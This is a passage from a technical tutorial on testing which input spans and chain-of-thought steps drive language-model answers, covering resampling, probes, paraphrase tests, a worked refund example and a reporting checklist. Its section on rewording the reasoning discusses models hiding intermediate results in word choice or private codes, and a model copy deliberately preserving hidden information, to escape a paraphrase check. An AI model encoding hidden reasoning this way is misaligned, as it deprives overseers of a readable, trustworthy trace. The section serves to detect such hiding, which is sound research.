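Swaps at the last token restored the original answers best in the middle-to-late layers. The pattern was similar whether the rewrites kept or reversed the meaning, although only two of the four models had enough changed answers to test the rewrites that kept it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the later computation is largely the same whatever caused the answer to change. Successful restoration at these sites is also weak evidence about meaning, since the activation may already contain the answer.

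Swapping the activations of the span itself is more informative for an audit, but it requires a paraphrase with the same number of tokens. Eliasof did this kind of swap with answer options that had different content. When the activations of a replacement option were copied into the original run at an early or middle layer, the model came to prefer the replacement's text in about one in ten examples. The replacement's relative score rose more than under the controls, which included random changes of equal size, in 70 of the 72 comparisons with clear results. The model may not switch more often because, by that layer, later tokens have already absorbed information from the original span, and the swap doesn't change those tokens. A tester should therefore try several layers before concluding that a span's activations don't matter.

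### When the test fails

A failed test may mean that the model is sensitive to wording, that a paraphrase was poor, or that the tester read the wrong layer. The controls usually distinguish between these explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase stands out and the others agree | That paraphrase changed the meaning | Have new readers compare it with the original |
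| Neither paraphrases nor changes of meaning move the activation | The layer or position doesn't carry the fact | Read other layers and positions |
| Paraphrases move the activation, but the output holds and swaps don't change it | Later layers ignore the movement | Look for a stable component, as Dasgupta and colleagues did |
| Most paraphrases change the output, and swaps carry the change over | Wording matters | Find out which words are responsible |

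Reading many layers and reporting the best one would bias the result, just as ranking and measuring spans on the same data does. The tester can use half of the paraphrases to choose the layer and the other half to run the test.

A fourth explanation is that the model didn't interpret the paraphrase correctly. If it handles "opened" correctly but not "was inaugurated", the output will change even though the model normally relies on the meaning. A quick way to check is to ask the model in a separate prompt what the paraphrased sentence means.

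To find which words are responsible, the tester can treat each word choice as a slot with two options, the original word and a synonym, and run random combinations. The additive and pairwise models from earlier sections then apply unchanged. Boix-Adsera and Tessler varied the phrasing of story prompts in this way and found that many small wording effects can add up. Replacing one word at a time takes fewer runs but can miss joint effects like the one in the trolley puzzle.

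## Applying the tests to a model's own reasoning steps

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This text becomes part of the input for the answer, so a tester can treat its sentences as spans. A document's sentences exist before the model runs, but the model writes each sentence of a trace after reading the earlier ones, so changing an early sentence could change everything that follows.

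Suppose a ticket costs $40, booking adds $5, and a user asks for the price of three tickets. The model writes:

1. "I'll add up the tickets and then add the fee once."
2. "Three tickets cost 3 × 40 = 120."
3. "With the fee, that makes 125."

If the tester deletes sentence 1 and keeps the other two, the answer is still 125, because sentence 3 states it. If the tester cuts the trace before sentence 1 and has the model continue from there 100 times, the model might charge the fee on every ticket and answer 135 in 40 of the runs. Sentence 1 therefore has almost no effect in the first experiment and an effect of 40 percentage points in the second.

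### Direct and total effects

A causal diagram for three sentences of a document has three arrows:

S₁ → answer, S₂ → answer, S₃ → answer

The diagram for a reasoning trace has the same three arrows and three more:

S₁ → S₂, S₁ → S₃, S₂ → S₃

The direct effect of S₁ follows only the arrow from S₁ to the answer. The total effect also includes the paths through S₂ and S₃. Deleting a sentence measures its direct effect if we keep the later sentences, and its total effect if we generate them again (resampling).

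| Experiment | What happens to the later sentences | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | They stay as they were | Direct effect |
| Replace the sentence and continue | The model writes new ones | Total effect |
| Demand an answer right after the sentence | There are none | How far the answer has settled by then |

None of these experiments removes the computation behind a sentence. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) assumes that before a model writes a step, it has already predicted that step and the reasoning after it. If so, deleting the written sentence leaves the prediction intact, and the model may write the step again.

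### Resampling in Thought Anchors

The best-known measurements of total effects come from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. They used DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average of 144 sentences. They tested each sentence S as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation starts with some replacement sentence T and ends with an answer.
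2. Cut the trace just after S and do the same.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations in which T differs in meaning from S, judged by the similarity of their sentence embeddings.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers by KL divergence.

importance(S) = D_KL( p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) )

If there are only two possible answers, and the right one appears in 30% of the runs without sentence S and 80% of the runs with it, the importance of S is 0.58 nats. If the percentages are swapped, it is 0.53. Both values are positive, so the measure doesn't show whether a sentence makes the right answer more or less likely.

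Sentences that make a plan, express doubt or return to an earlier point had the highest average importance. Sentences that carry out calculations had less, although they made up about a third of the text. But when Bogdan and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence instead of letting it continue, calculations had the largest effect, because a plan changes the answer only once the model has carried it out.

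One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reached the right answer, 19, fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and rose sharply at sentence 13. Sentence 13 is only a proposal to convert the number to decimal first. In a summary of the work, Bogdan and Macar say that this sentence determines the content of all the later ones.

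Bogdan and colleagues also estimated direct effects between sentences by blocking attention to one sentence and measuring how the predictions for each later sentence changed. The rank correlation between these estimates and the resampling results averaged only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They take this as support for both methods, since resampling is noisy and the two measure partly different things. But with a correlation this low, a tester can't substitute one method for the other.

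The importance of planning may be specific to mathematics. In a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the resampling method to 18 invented criminal cases on which a model's verdict varied. The sentences with the most influence on Llama 70B's verdicts mostly recalled facts of the case. Both studies chose problems with uncertain outcomes, where a single sentence can change the answer most.

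### Whether a few steps carry the effect

Bogdan and colleagues describe thought anchors as sentences with "outsized importance". This suggests locality, but their KL divergences are not parts of a total, so a tester can't calculate a top-k share from them or their averages by type of sentence. The researchers released the rollouts, from which a tester could calculate the share using a different measure.

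Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure that suits the purpose. Let V(t) be the probability that the model ends with its original answer if it continues from the first t steps. The advantage of step t is

A(t) = V(t) − V(t − 1)

The advantages of all the steps add up to V(end) − V(0), the total rise in probability from the prompt to the finished trace. The share of the top k steps is the sum of the k largest advantages divided by that rise. (As with SHAP, the sum matches the total by construction.)

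In one geometry problem, a step where the model found a sign error raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The total rise can't exceed 100 percentage points, so this step accounted for at least 42% of it. A similar-sounding earlier step had no effect.

Du and colleagues measured how common this is in wrong answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Without the models' "thinking" mode, which produces much longer traces, a single step covered at least half the rise in 48% to 56% of cases. With thinking mode, which they tested only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 24%, and a gradual rise was more than twice as common. So a top-1 share of 50% is ordinary for short traces and less so for long ones. The results for short traces are also less informative than they look, because the decisive step in a wrong answer was often the one that stated the answer.

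A step counts as consequential if it very likely changes the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps met this standard for the smallest model without thinking mode. Like the earlier counts of influential sentences in a document, this low percentage doesn't establish locality by itself, because many steps with smaller effects could together account for most of the rise in probability.

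Noise can create false anchors. Du and colleagues ran 50 continuations from each step, so when the measured rates are near 50%, the difference between neighbouring steps has a standard error of 10 percentage points. In a trace of 300 steps with no real effects, the largest apparent jump would be nearly 30 points. They deal with this by looking for lasting changes in the rate, which pools the continuations from many steps on either side of a jump.

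Other evidence points to a sudden decision. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the answer's probability at the end of each step and found that it often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. However, these measurements can miss an earlier sentence that made the outcome likely, such as sentence 13 in the binary problem.

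A less local test keeps only some of the steps and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, cut each mathematics trace at the point where it was sufficient for the right answer, then deleted steps one at a time for as long as the answer stayed right. They had already removed any step that gave the answer by itself. Across five models and two datasets, the remaining steps made up on average 18% to 31% of the shortened trace. Deleting steps in random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%, so there may be smaller sufficient sets that neither search found.

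Both results can hold for the same trace. In the binary problem, one sentence led the model to the right method, but the model still needed many lines of arithmetic to get the answer. Anyone who reports that "one step carried the effect" should make clear that this refers to the change in probability, not to how much reasoning the answer needs.

Many answers depend little on the reasoning steps, so there is little effect to divide among them. In 61% of the small Qwen3 model's responses with thinking mode on, the chance of reaching the correct answer was above 50% from the first step to the last. Du and colleagues also gave the model moral dilemmas with and without a hint that an expert favoured one answer. At least one step was consequential in 58% of traces without the hint but in only 15% with it, because the hint had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began.

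### Predicting important steps from activations

Resampling takes a lot of computation. The traces in *Thought Anchors* average 4,208 tokens, so generating 100 continuations from each of 144 sentences takes about 30 million tokens per trace if each continuation is as long as the text it replaces. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, needs one pass over the trace. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports that probes find important sentences reliably and reduce the computation by "many orders of magnitude".

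Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations to predict whether their search had to keep a reasoning step or could remove it. The probes were right at least 80% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of both kinds of step, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, was right at most 60% of the time. The activations at a step can't reflect anything the model writes later, so this information was available before the model wrote the later steps.

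The probe's accuracy would probably be lower on a complete trace. The search first screened out steps with little influence on the answer, then tried to delete the rest. Nikankin and colleagues labelled the screened-out steps "removable" and left out those deleted in the second stage, which are likely to be the borderline cases. Important steps are also rarer in a complete trace than in a balanced test set. If 25% of steps are important and a probe is right 80% of the time on both kinds, 57% of the steps it flags will be important. If only 2% of steps are important, about 8% of the flagged steps will be. An auditor can use a probe to choose which steps to resample, but still has to resample them.

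Reading the trace is a poor alternative to testing it. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify consequential steps from the text, and even the best model scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task did much better on traces that ended in wrong answers, but still did poorly on those that ended in right ones.

### The effect of single words

Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, measured direct effects on a much finer scale. They deleted one earlier word at a time and measured how much the model's prediction for the next token changed, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence. In the two examples they plot, most words have little effect and a few have a large one. Some of those few are far back, so the effect doesn't fade smoothly with distance.

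Barenholtz found a smooth decline with distance in ordinary prose, but he averaged the effects of whole sentences over many passages. Averaging would hide irregular spikes like these, so the two findings don't conflict.

Some of the influential words seem irrelevant. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of the next word, "complete", from 14.4% to 8.5%, which left "significant" as the most likely word at 12.1%. Jiang and colleagues then asked the models whether deleting such words would change the next word. The models wrongly answered no for 11% to 80% of these words, depending on the model and dataset.

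These effects are sharp but may not matter to the final answer. When two candidate words are nearly tied, a small change is enough to switch which one ranks first, and a model that samples its words would often have written the other one anyway. Deleting "and" can also make a sentence ungrammatical, so part of the effect may come from the broken grammar.

A single word can also change a model's final answer, though Jiang and colleagues tested this with words in the prompt. They found the most influential of the prompt words that the model judged irrelevant, blanked that word's stored keys and values (the data that attention reads), and had the model answer again. Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.3% to 81.2%, compared with 73.5% when they blanked a random candidate word. Gemma-3-12B improved much less, from 86.5% to 87.8%.

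### Why the effects of steps rarely add up

An additive model is a reasonable first guess for a document but a poor one for a trace. If an answer depends on five steps, each using the result of the one before, and the model can't fill in a missing step, then the answer behaves like the pair function with five spans instead of two. At a keep rate of one half, the best additive model explains only 5/31 (16%) of the variance.

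Adding up total effects also counts the same path more than once. Suppose that, in a linear model, step 1 affects the answer only through step 2. The effect of step 1 on step 2 is 0.8, and the effect of step 2 on the answer is 0.5. Step 1 then has a direct effect of 0 on the answer and a total effect of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total effects of the two steps sum to 0.9, but removing both steps changes the answer by only 0.5.

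Models also restate parts of their input in their reasoning traces. When JeaniceK and colleagues deleted a sentence from the description of a criminal case and kept the reasoning fixed, the main effect was on the sentences in the trace that restated it. An auditor who wants to know whether a verdict depends on a fact in a document should delete the fact and let the model reason from the beginning, because the old trace would keep the fact in the input.

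Resampling has a similar gap. Bogdan and colleagues check that the replacement sentence differs from the original, but the model may make the same point five sentences later. A total effect near zero then shows that the answer didn't depend on the model making the point in that sentence, but the answer may still depend on the point itself. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a model can evaluate reliably from any stage. A step that works out one part of the expression has an advantage of zero, even though an error in that part could have made the answer wrong.

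The tester can find such recoveries by replacing a sentence and counting how often a later one reappears. Bogdan and colleagues did this for a problem about counting the digits in page numbers. The sentence that planned to count the 4s in the units place raised by 39 percentage points the probability of a later sentence that began the count. Measurements like this estimate the effect of one sentence on a later one, which an additive model leaves out.

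In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues build a causal model of this kind, in which parts of the trace can affect later parts. The number of runs it needs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. A simpler option is to merge the sentences of each calculation into one span. In the binary problem, the conversion to decimal and the conversion to binary would each be one span. The second span still depends on the first, but the tester no longer has to interpret fragments of arithmetic.

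### Rewording the reasoning

The paraphrase test also works on a reasoning trace. If the model gives the same answers after someone else has reworded its reasoning, the stated meaning is enough to produce those answers.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) discusses a strict paraphrasing test, in which a paraphraser rewrites the reasoning after every step or every few steps. Rewriting only the finished trace is a weaker test, because a model could hide intermediate results in its choice of words and then state the conclusion plainly. The paraphrase would remove the hidden results but keep the conclusion. The paraphraser could also replace anything without a clear meaning, such as a 20-digit number that doesn't follow from the rest of the text.

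It is not clear how well current models cope with paraphrases of their own reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues cite a 2026 study by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata in which rewording reduced performance moderately. One reason was that it removed hedging words. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which suggests that models can cope with some kinds of paraphrase after training, but they point out that the experiment was different. Anthropic trained a base model on either original or paraphrased traces and found similar performance. This shows that paraphrases are good training material, but not that a model can continue from a paraphrase of its own reasoning.

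The loss from removing hedges is hard to interpret because removing them also changes the meaning. A reader who sees "maybe" knows that the result needs checking, and in *Thought Anchors*, sentences that express doubt were among the most influential. The checks on paraphrases from the previous section therefore have to cover the writer's degree of confidence as well as the facts.

The test also needs problems that the model can't solve without reasoning, since otherwise any rewording would pass. Nikankin and colleagues kept only problems on which the model failed at least four times out of five when it had to answer immediately. Suppose accuracy on such problems is 10% without reasoning, 80% with the original traces and 76% with paraphrases. The paraphrases preserve 66 of the 70 percentage points that reasoning added, or 94%. As a control, the tester can change a number in the middle of a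 trace and check whether the answer changes to match. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have corrected the error or ignored the step, and the tester can often tell which from the text the model writes next.

A model could pass the paraphrasing test and still be using words in a private sense. Sheffield and colleagues give the example of "good" secretly meaning "bad", which a paraphrase would preserve, though they think a model is unlikely to arrive at a sophisticated code of this kind. They are more concerned about a model that hides its reasoning only on a few important occasions, because this would barely change its average accuracy. A weak paraphraser may also lose important content, and a copy of the model under test might preserve the hidden information on purpose.

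## A complete test on one example, and what to report

Consider a prompt of eight sentences followed by the question "Should the shop refund this customer?" The prompt and all its numbers are invented, so we know what each test ought to find. The output score is the log-odds of "yes" against "no":

f(m) = −2 + 3m₁ + 1.5m₂ + 2m₃m₄ + 0.2(m₅ + m₆ + m₇ + m₈)

| Span | Sentence | Leave-one-out effect | Weight in the best additive model |
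|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | The customer wrote to the shop on the day of delivery. | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Gold members can get a refund on any item. | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | The customer is a gold member. | 2 | 1 |
| 5–8 | Four sentences on the colour, price, payment and courier | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |

With all eight sentences, the log-odds are 5.3, a probability of 99.5%. With only the question, they are −2, a probability of 12%. The total effect is the difference in log-odds, 7.3.

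### Which sentences carry the effect

The leave-one-out effects sum to 9.3, which is 2 more than the total effect, because they count the joint effect of sentences 3 and 4 twice. The double counting also affects the effective number of spans, which falls from 4.5 to 3.5 if we merge sentences 3 and 4 into one unit.

| Sentences | Effect lost by removing them | Effect restored by keeping only them | Probability of "yes" after removal |
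|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4 | 68% | 68% | 57% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 89% | 62% | 23% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 89% | 89% | 23% |
| Three at random (average) | 45% | 30% | |
| Four at random (average) | 58% | 42% | |

Sentences 1, 3 and 4 have the largest leave-one-out effects, but ten of the 56 possible sets of three have a larger effect when deleted together. Deleting sentence 4 changes nothing once sentence 3 is gone, so choosing sentences by this ranking wastes one of the three deletions. An auditor who deleted these three would see the model still answer "yes" and might conclude that the answer doesn't depend on a few sentences, even though deleting 1, 2 and 3 changes it to "no".

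The output depends mostly on four sentences, but they are half of the text. Four sentences chosen at random take away 58% of the effect on average, so 89% is a modest result. The claim of locality would be much stronger if four sentences out of 98 took away 89%.

### What the additive model gets wrong

Eight spans give only 256 masks, so the tester can run them all. The best additive model has an R² of 0.93 at a keep rate of 0.5. A new fit at a keep rate of 0.9 reaches 0.98. Both pass the R² threshold of 0.9 suggested earlier.

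The model fitted at 0.5 predicts that deleting sentence 3 will lower the log-odds by 1, but the true drop is 2. It correctly predicts a drop of 2 when sentences 3 and 4 are both deleted. The model fitted at 0.9 gives each of these sentences a weight of 1.8, so its prediction is close for deleting one but much too high for deleting both (3.6 instead of 2). An auditor who wants to know the effect of a particular deletion should therefore run it, however high the R² is. In this example, adding a term for the pair removes the error completely.

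### How short the explanation is

Naming four sentences out of eight takes 6.1 bits, and naming a subset of any size takes 8, so the saving is too small to mean much. With 98 sentences, naming four would take 21.8 bits, and naming a subset of any size would take 98.

Counting the weights as well, at 8 bits each, gives a more useful comparison. The errors in this table are for a keep rate of one half:

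| Explanation | Bits | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1 to 4, separate weights | 46 | 8% |
| Sentences 1 and 2, and the joint effect of 3 and 4 | 45 | 1% |
| All eight sentences, separate weights | 72 | 7% |

The explanation with the joint effect is the shortest and most accurate of the three. It is also easy to understand, because a rule about gold members matters only if the customer is one.

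The size of the smallest sufficient set depends on the tolerance. If "yes" only has to stay more likely than "no", sentence 1 alone is enough, and gives "yes" a probability of 73%. If that probability has to stay within 10 percentage points of the original, the smallest set is sentences 1 and 2. Restoring 80% of the total effect requires sentences 1 to 4. If a report states no tolerance, readers can't tell which of these criteria "one sentence was sufficient" refers to.

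### Rewording the sentence about the lid

A full paraphrase test would need at least ten rewordings of each important sentence, but a few rewordings of sentence 1 are enough to show how to read the results. These log-odds are also invented.

| Version of sentence 1 | Log-odds of "yes" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The kettle arrived with a cracked lid. (original) | 5.3 | |
| On arrival, the kettle's lid had a crack in it. | 5.2 | −0.1 |
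| The kettle came with its lid cracked. | 5.4 | +0.1 |
| There was a crack in the kettle's lid when it arrived. | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| The kettle arrived with a slightly cracked lid. | 3.9 | −1.4 |
| The kettle arrived with a polished lid. | 2.2 | −3.1 |
| The kettle arrived with an undamaged lid. | 1.8 | −3.5 |
| (Sentence removed) | 2.3 | −3.0 |

The first three rewordings change the log-odds by 0.17 on average, about 6% of the effect of removing the sentence. This supports the claim that the answer depends on the fact and not on its wording. The version with "slightly" isn't a fair paraphrase, because it adds information that a reasonable shop might care about. Readers should reject it before the model runs, since dropping it only after seeing the 3.9 would be choosing the data to suit the conclusion.

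Calling the lid polished gives no information about damage and has about the same effect as leaving the sentence out. Calling it undamaged counts against a refund, so the score falls further. These results don't show whether the model's activations are stable, which takes a separate test.

### What each pattern of results supports

Removing sentences 1, 2 and 3 reduces the effect more than removing 1, 3 and 4, but keeping only 1, 3 and 4 restores more of it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that rankings can reverse like this between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the squared error of the changes that an attribution predicts. They argue that highlighting a passage leaves the claim unclear. It could mean that the output needs these words or that they are enough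 to produce it, and the two readings call for different tests.

They argue that the use of the explanation must determine which test applies. Their case study is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley contributions, measured against an approved applicant. In the kettle example, the Shapley values are the same as the additive weights in the first table, so a notice with two reasons would list sentences 1 and 2. A notice based on leave-one-out effects would list sentence 1 and either 3 or 4. Both results are calculated correctly, so whoever writes the notice has to defend the choice of measure.

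It is better to publish both measures than to combine them in one score, which doesn't avoid the choice. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* multiplies the share of task accuracy restored by the share lost and takes the square root. With a single sentence highlighted, this score would be zero both for two duplicate sentences and for two sentences that work only together, although these are opposite cases.

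| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Removing the top spans loses most of the effect, keeping only them restores most of it, and random sets of equal length do much worse | The output depends mainly on these spans |
| Removing them loses most of the effect, but keeping only them restores little | The output needs these spans together with other text |
| Removing them loses little, but keeping only them restores most | These spans are enough, but other text can do the same job |
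| Both shares are small | None yet: the effect may be diffuse, or the ranking may have missed a joint effect |
| The total effect is small | None about which spans matter: the model may already have known the answer |
| Additive R² is high and a few weights dominate | On masks like those tested, a few separate effects predict the score |
| Additive R² is high and the weights are similar | Separate effects predict the score, but no short list does |
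| Additive R² is low, but a model with pairs does well | The named pairs have joint effects |
| Models with pairs also do badly | Only the drops and scores for sets that the tester actually ran |
| Paraphrases leave the output alone and changes of meaning move it | The output depends on the stated fact, across the wordings tested |
| Faithful paraphrases move the output | The output depends partly on wording |

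The model's prior knowledge can also change which passages rank highest, even when the text stays the same. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compares passage rankings before and after fine-tuning, which puts knowledge from the documents into the model's weights. For Llama-3-8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the attribution method, on a scale where 1 means the rankings are identical.

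### Choosing thresholds before the run

An auditor who examines many prompts needs a rule for when one passes, such as "three sentences carry at least 80% of the effect". The kettle prompt fails this rule if the three sentences are chosen by ranking their leave-one-out effects, because they carry only 68% of the effect, but it passes with 89% if they are chosen by a joint search. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance how to choose the sentences, as well as how many to choose and what percentage to require.

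*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) lists three requirements for a refutable claim: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure. For the kettle prompt, a suitable claim would be that removing sentences 1, 2 and 3 loses at least 80% of the effect, and that fewer than 5% of all sets of three sentences do the same. This claim holds, since only two of the 56 sets reach 80%. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) points out that if the threshold is set beforehand, a claim that misses it can't be quietly replaced with a weaker one.

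A fixed threshold doesn't help if other reasonable settings would reverse the result. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits, which are sets of internal connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. Mahale ran GPT-2-small on sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published work. Of these, 7,561 returned a usable circuit, and each circuit yielded a short statement about its size and its place in the network. Pairs of these statements differed 73.2% of the time, far above the 20% threshold Mahale had set in advance. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common placed it in late layers.

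Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. Fixing the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, reduced it by less than 0.1 percentage points. A confidence interval over prompts would therefore have missed nearly all of the instability. The study covers circuits in one model on one task, so its percentages don't carry over to sentences. But an audit of sentences involves a similar number of choices, so it should repeat the main result with at least a second removal method and a second keep rate. *ICE* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores for attributions depend on how the tester removes text, across several languages.

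### Reporting many prompts

Suppose three sentences account for 95% of the effect in each of 20 prompts and 45% in each of another 20. The mean share is 70%, but no prompt has a share near that. A histogram, or the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, would show the two groups. Prompts with a tiny total effect need a separate count, because dividing by that total can produce enormous shares that would distort the mean.

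Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show how a good average can hide such groups. They looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B for a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box. It reproduced 92% of the model's normal performance on addition and 70% on the boxes. But the circuit they found from addition alone scored −17% on the boxes, and the one from the boxes alone scored 12% on addition. The combined circuit had therefore merged two different mechanisms, which its scores did not reveal. Even within a single task, the circuits for two prompt variants each worked on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

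Averages can also lose the direction of an effect, since the same kind of sentence may favour an answer in one prompt and count against it in another. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores for GPT-2-small's internal features with the measured effects of removing those features. In one of their two set-ups, among the features active in a sentence, the scores for that sentence had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with the signed effects. Scores averaged over many sentences had a correlation of −0.31, which means they tended to rank the features in the wrong order.

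### Intervals by prompt

Running 100 masks on each of 40 prompts gives 4,000 scores but only 40 independent cases. More masks make the estimate for each prompt more precise without showing how other prompts would behave. If the true shares vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the mean over 40 prompts can't fall below about 3.2 points, however many masks are run.

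An interval should therefore come from resampling whole prompts:

1. Calculate the result for each prompt, such as the share of the top three sentences.
2. Draw 40 prompts at random with replacement, and keep all the masks and paraphrases of each prompt together.
3. Calculate the median of the 40 results.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians.

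If several prompts share a document, the tester should resample documents instead. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this by resampling whole source tables. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on the DROP reading test. But in *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling by shared context widened the intervals by only 11% to 27%. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions.

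Resampling also gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few prompts. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known answers and found that both the bootstrap (the resampling method above) and the usual formula based on the normal distribution have this problem. With 100 independent questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Miller's correction for groups didn't solve the problem in small samples.

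Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for the share of prompts that pass a threshold. If 30 of 40 independent prompts pass, the Wilson interval runs from 60% to 86%. If all 40 pass, it runs from 91% to 100%, while the usual formula gives an interval of zero width.

An audit that runs many tests is also likely to produce false positives. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one is 64%. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's main comparison, only 6 of 15 correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The report should give the total number of tests, including those without a significant result.

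### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey advise checking three things before treating a disagreement between two attribution tools as real: that both tools score the same output over the same spans, that they define a missing span the same way, and that both use enough samples. Agreement is also weak evidence that the tools are right. Xie and Al-Moubayed found correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between attribution methods that matched the measured effects poorly.

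Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions. It covers the model and its score, the features, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the sampling, the method's guarantees, its approximation error, sanity checks, a test of faithfulness or stability, and known failure modes. The version below adapts the checklist to text and adds joint effects, paraphrases and multiple prompts.

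Testers should state the unit of text they removed, because results for sentences may not hold for words. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), deleting words instead of sentences lowered a measure of agreement between different models' attributions from 0.451 to 0.168. Testers should also state the removal method and the tolerance. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The definition also requires that the model's training covered the altered inputs, which may not be true of texts with missing sentences.

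| Item | What to report | Entry for the kettle prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model and score | Model version, sampling settings and the exact quantity scored | Invented function; log-odds of "yes" against "no" |
| Spans | Unit, number, length and any text that always stays | 8 sentences; the question always stays |
| Removal | Method, and the main result under a second method | Deletion; no second method |
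| Masks | Keep rates, number of masks, seeds and repeats | All 256 masks; exact scores |
| Guarantees | What holds by construction and so is not evidence | Shapley values sum to the total effect |
| Total effect | Scores and probabilities with all spans and with none | 7.3; from 12% to 99.5% |
| Locality | How the tester chose the top spans, the shares lost and restored, and random sets for comparison | Sentences 1–4: 89% lost and 89% restored; random sets of four: 58% and 42% |
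| Additivity | Held-out R² at two keep rates, the noise ceiling, and errors on the deletions that matter | 0.93 and 0.98; no noise; predicts 1 instead of 2 for sentence 3 |
| Joint effects | Pairs or larger sets tested, and their sizes | Sentences 3 and 4: 2 |
| Compression | Length, error and the tolerance for "sufficient" | 45 bits with 1% unexplained; four sentences restore 80% |
| Sanity check | Held-out R² after shuffling the scores among the masks | Should be about zero or below |
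| Paraphrases | Number, controls and who checked the meaning | 3 accepted, 1 rejected; too few for a real audit |
| Prompts | Number of prompts and groups, thresholds and when the tester set them, distribution, intervals and number of tests | One prompt, so no interval |
| Known failures | Duplicates, opposing effects, prior knowledge and unnatural inputs | Leave-one-out counts the pair twice |
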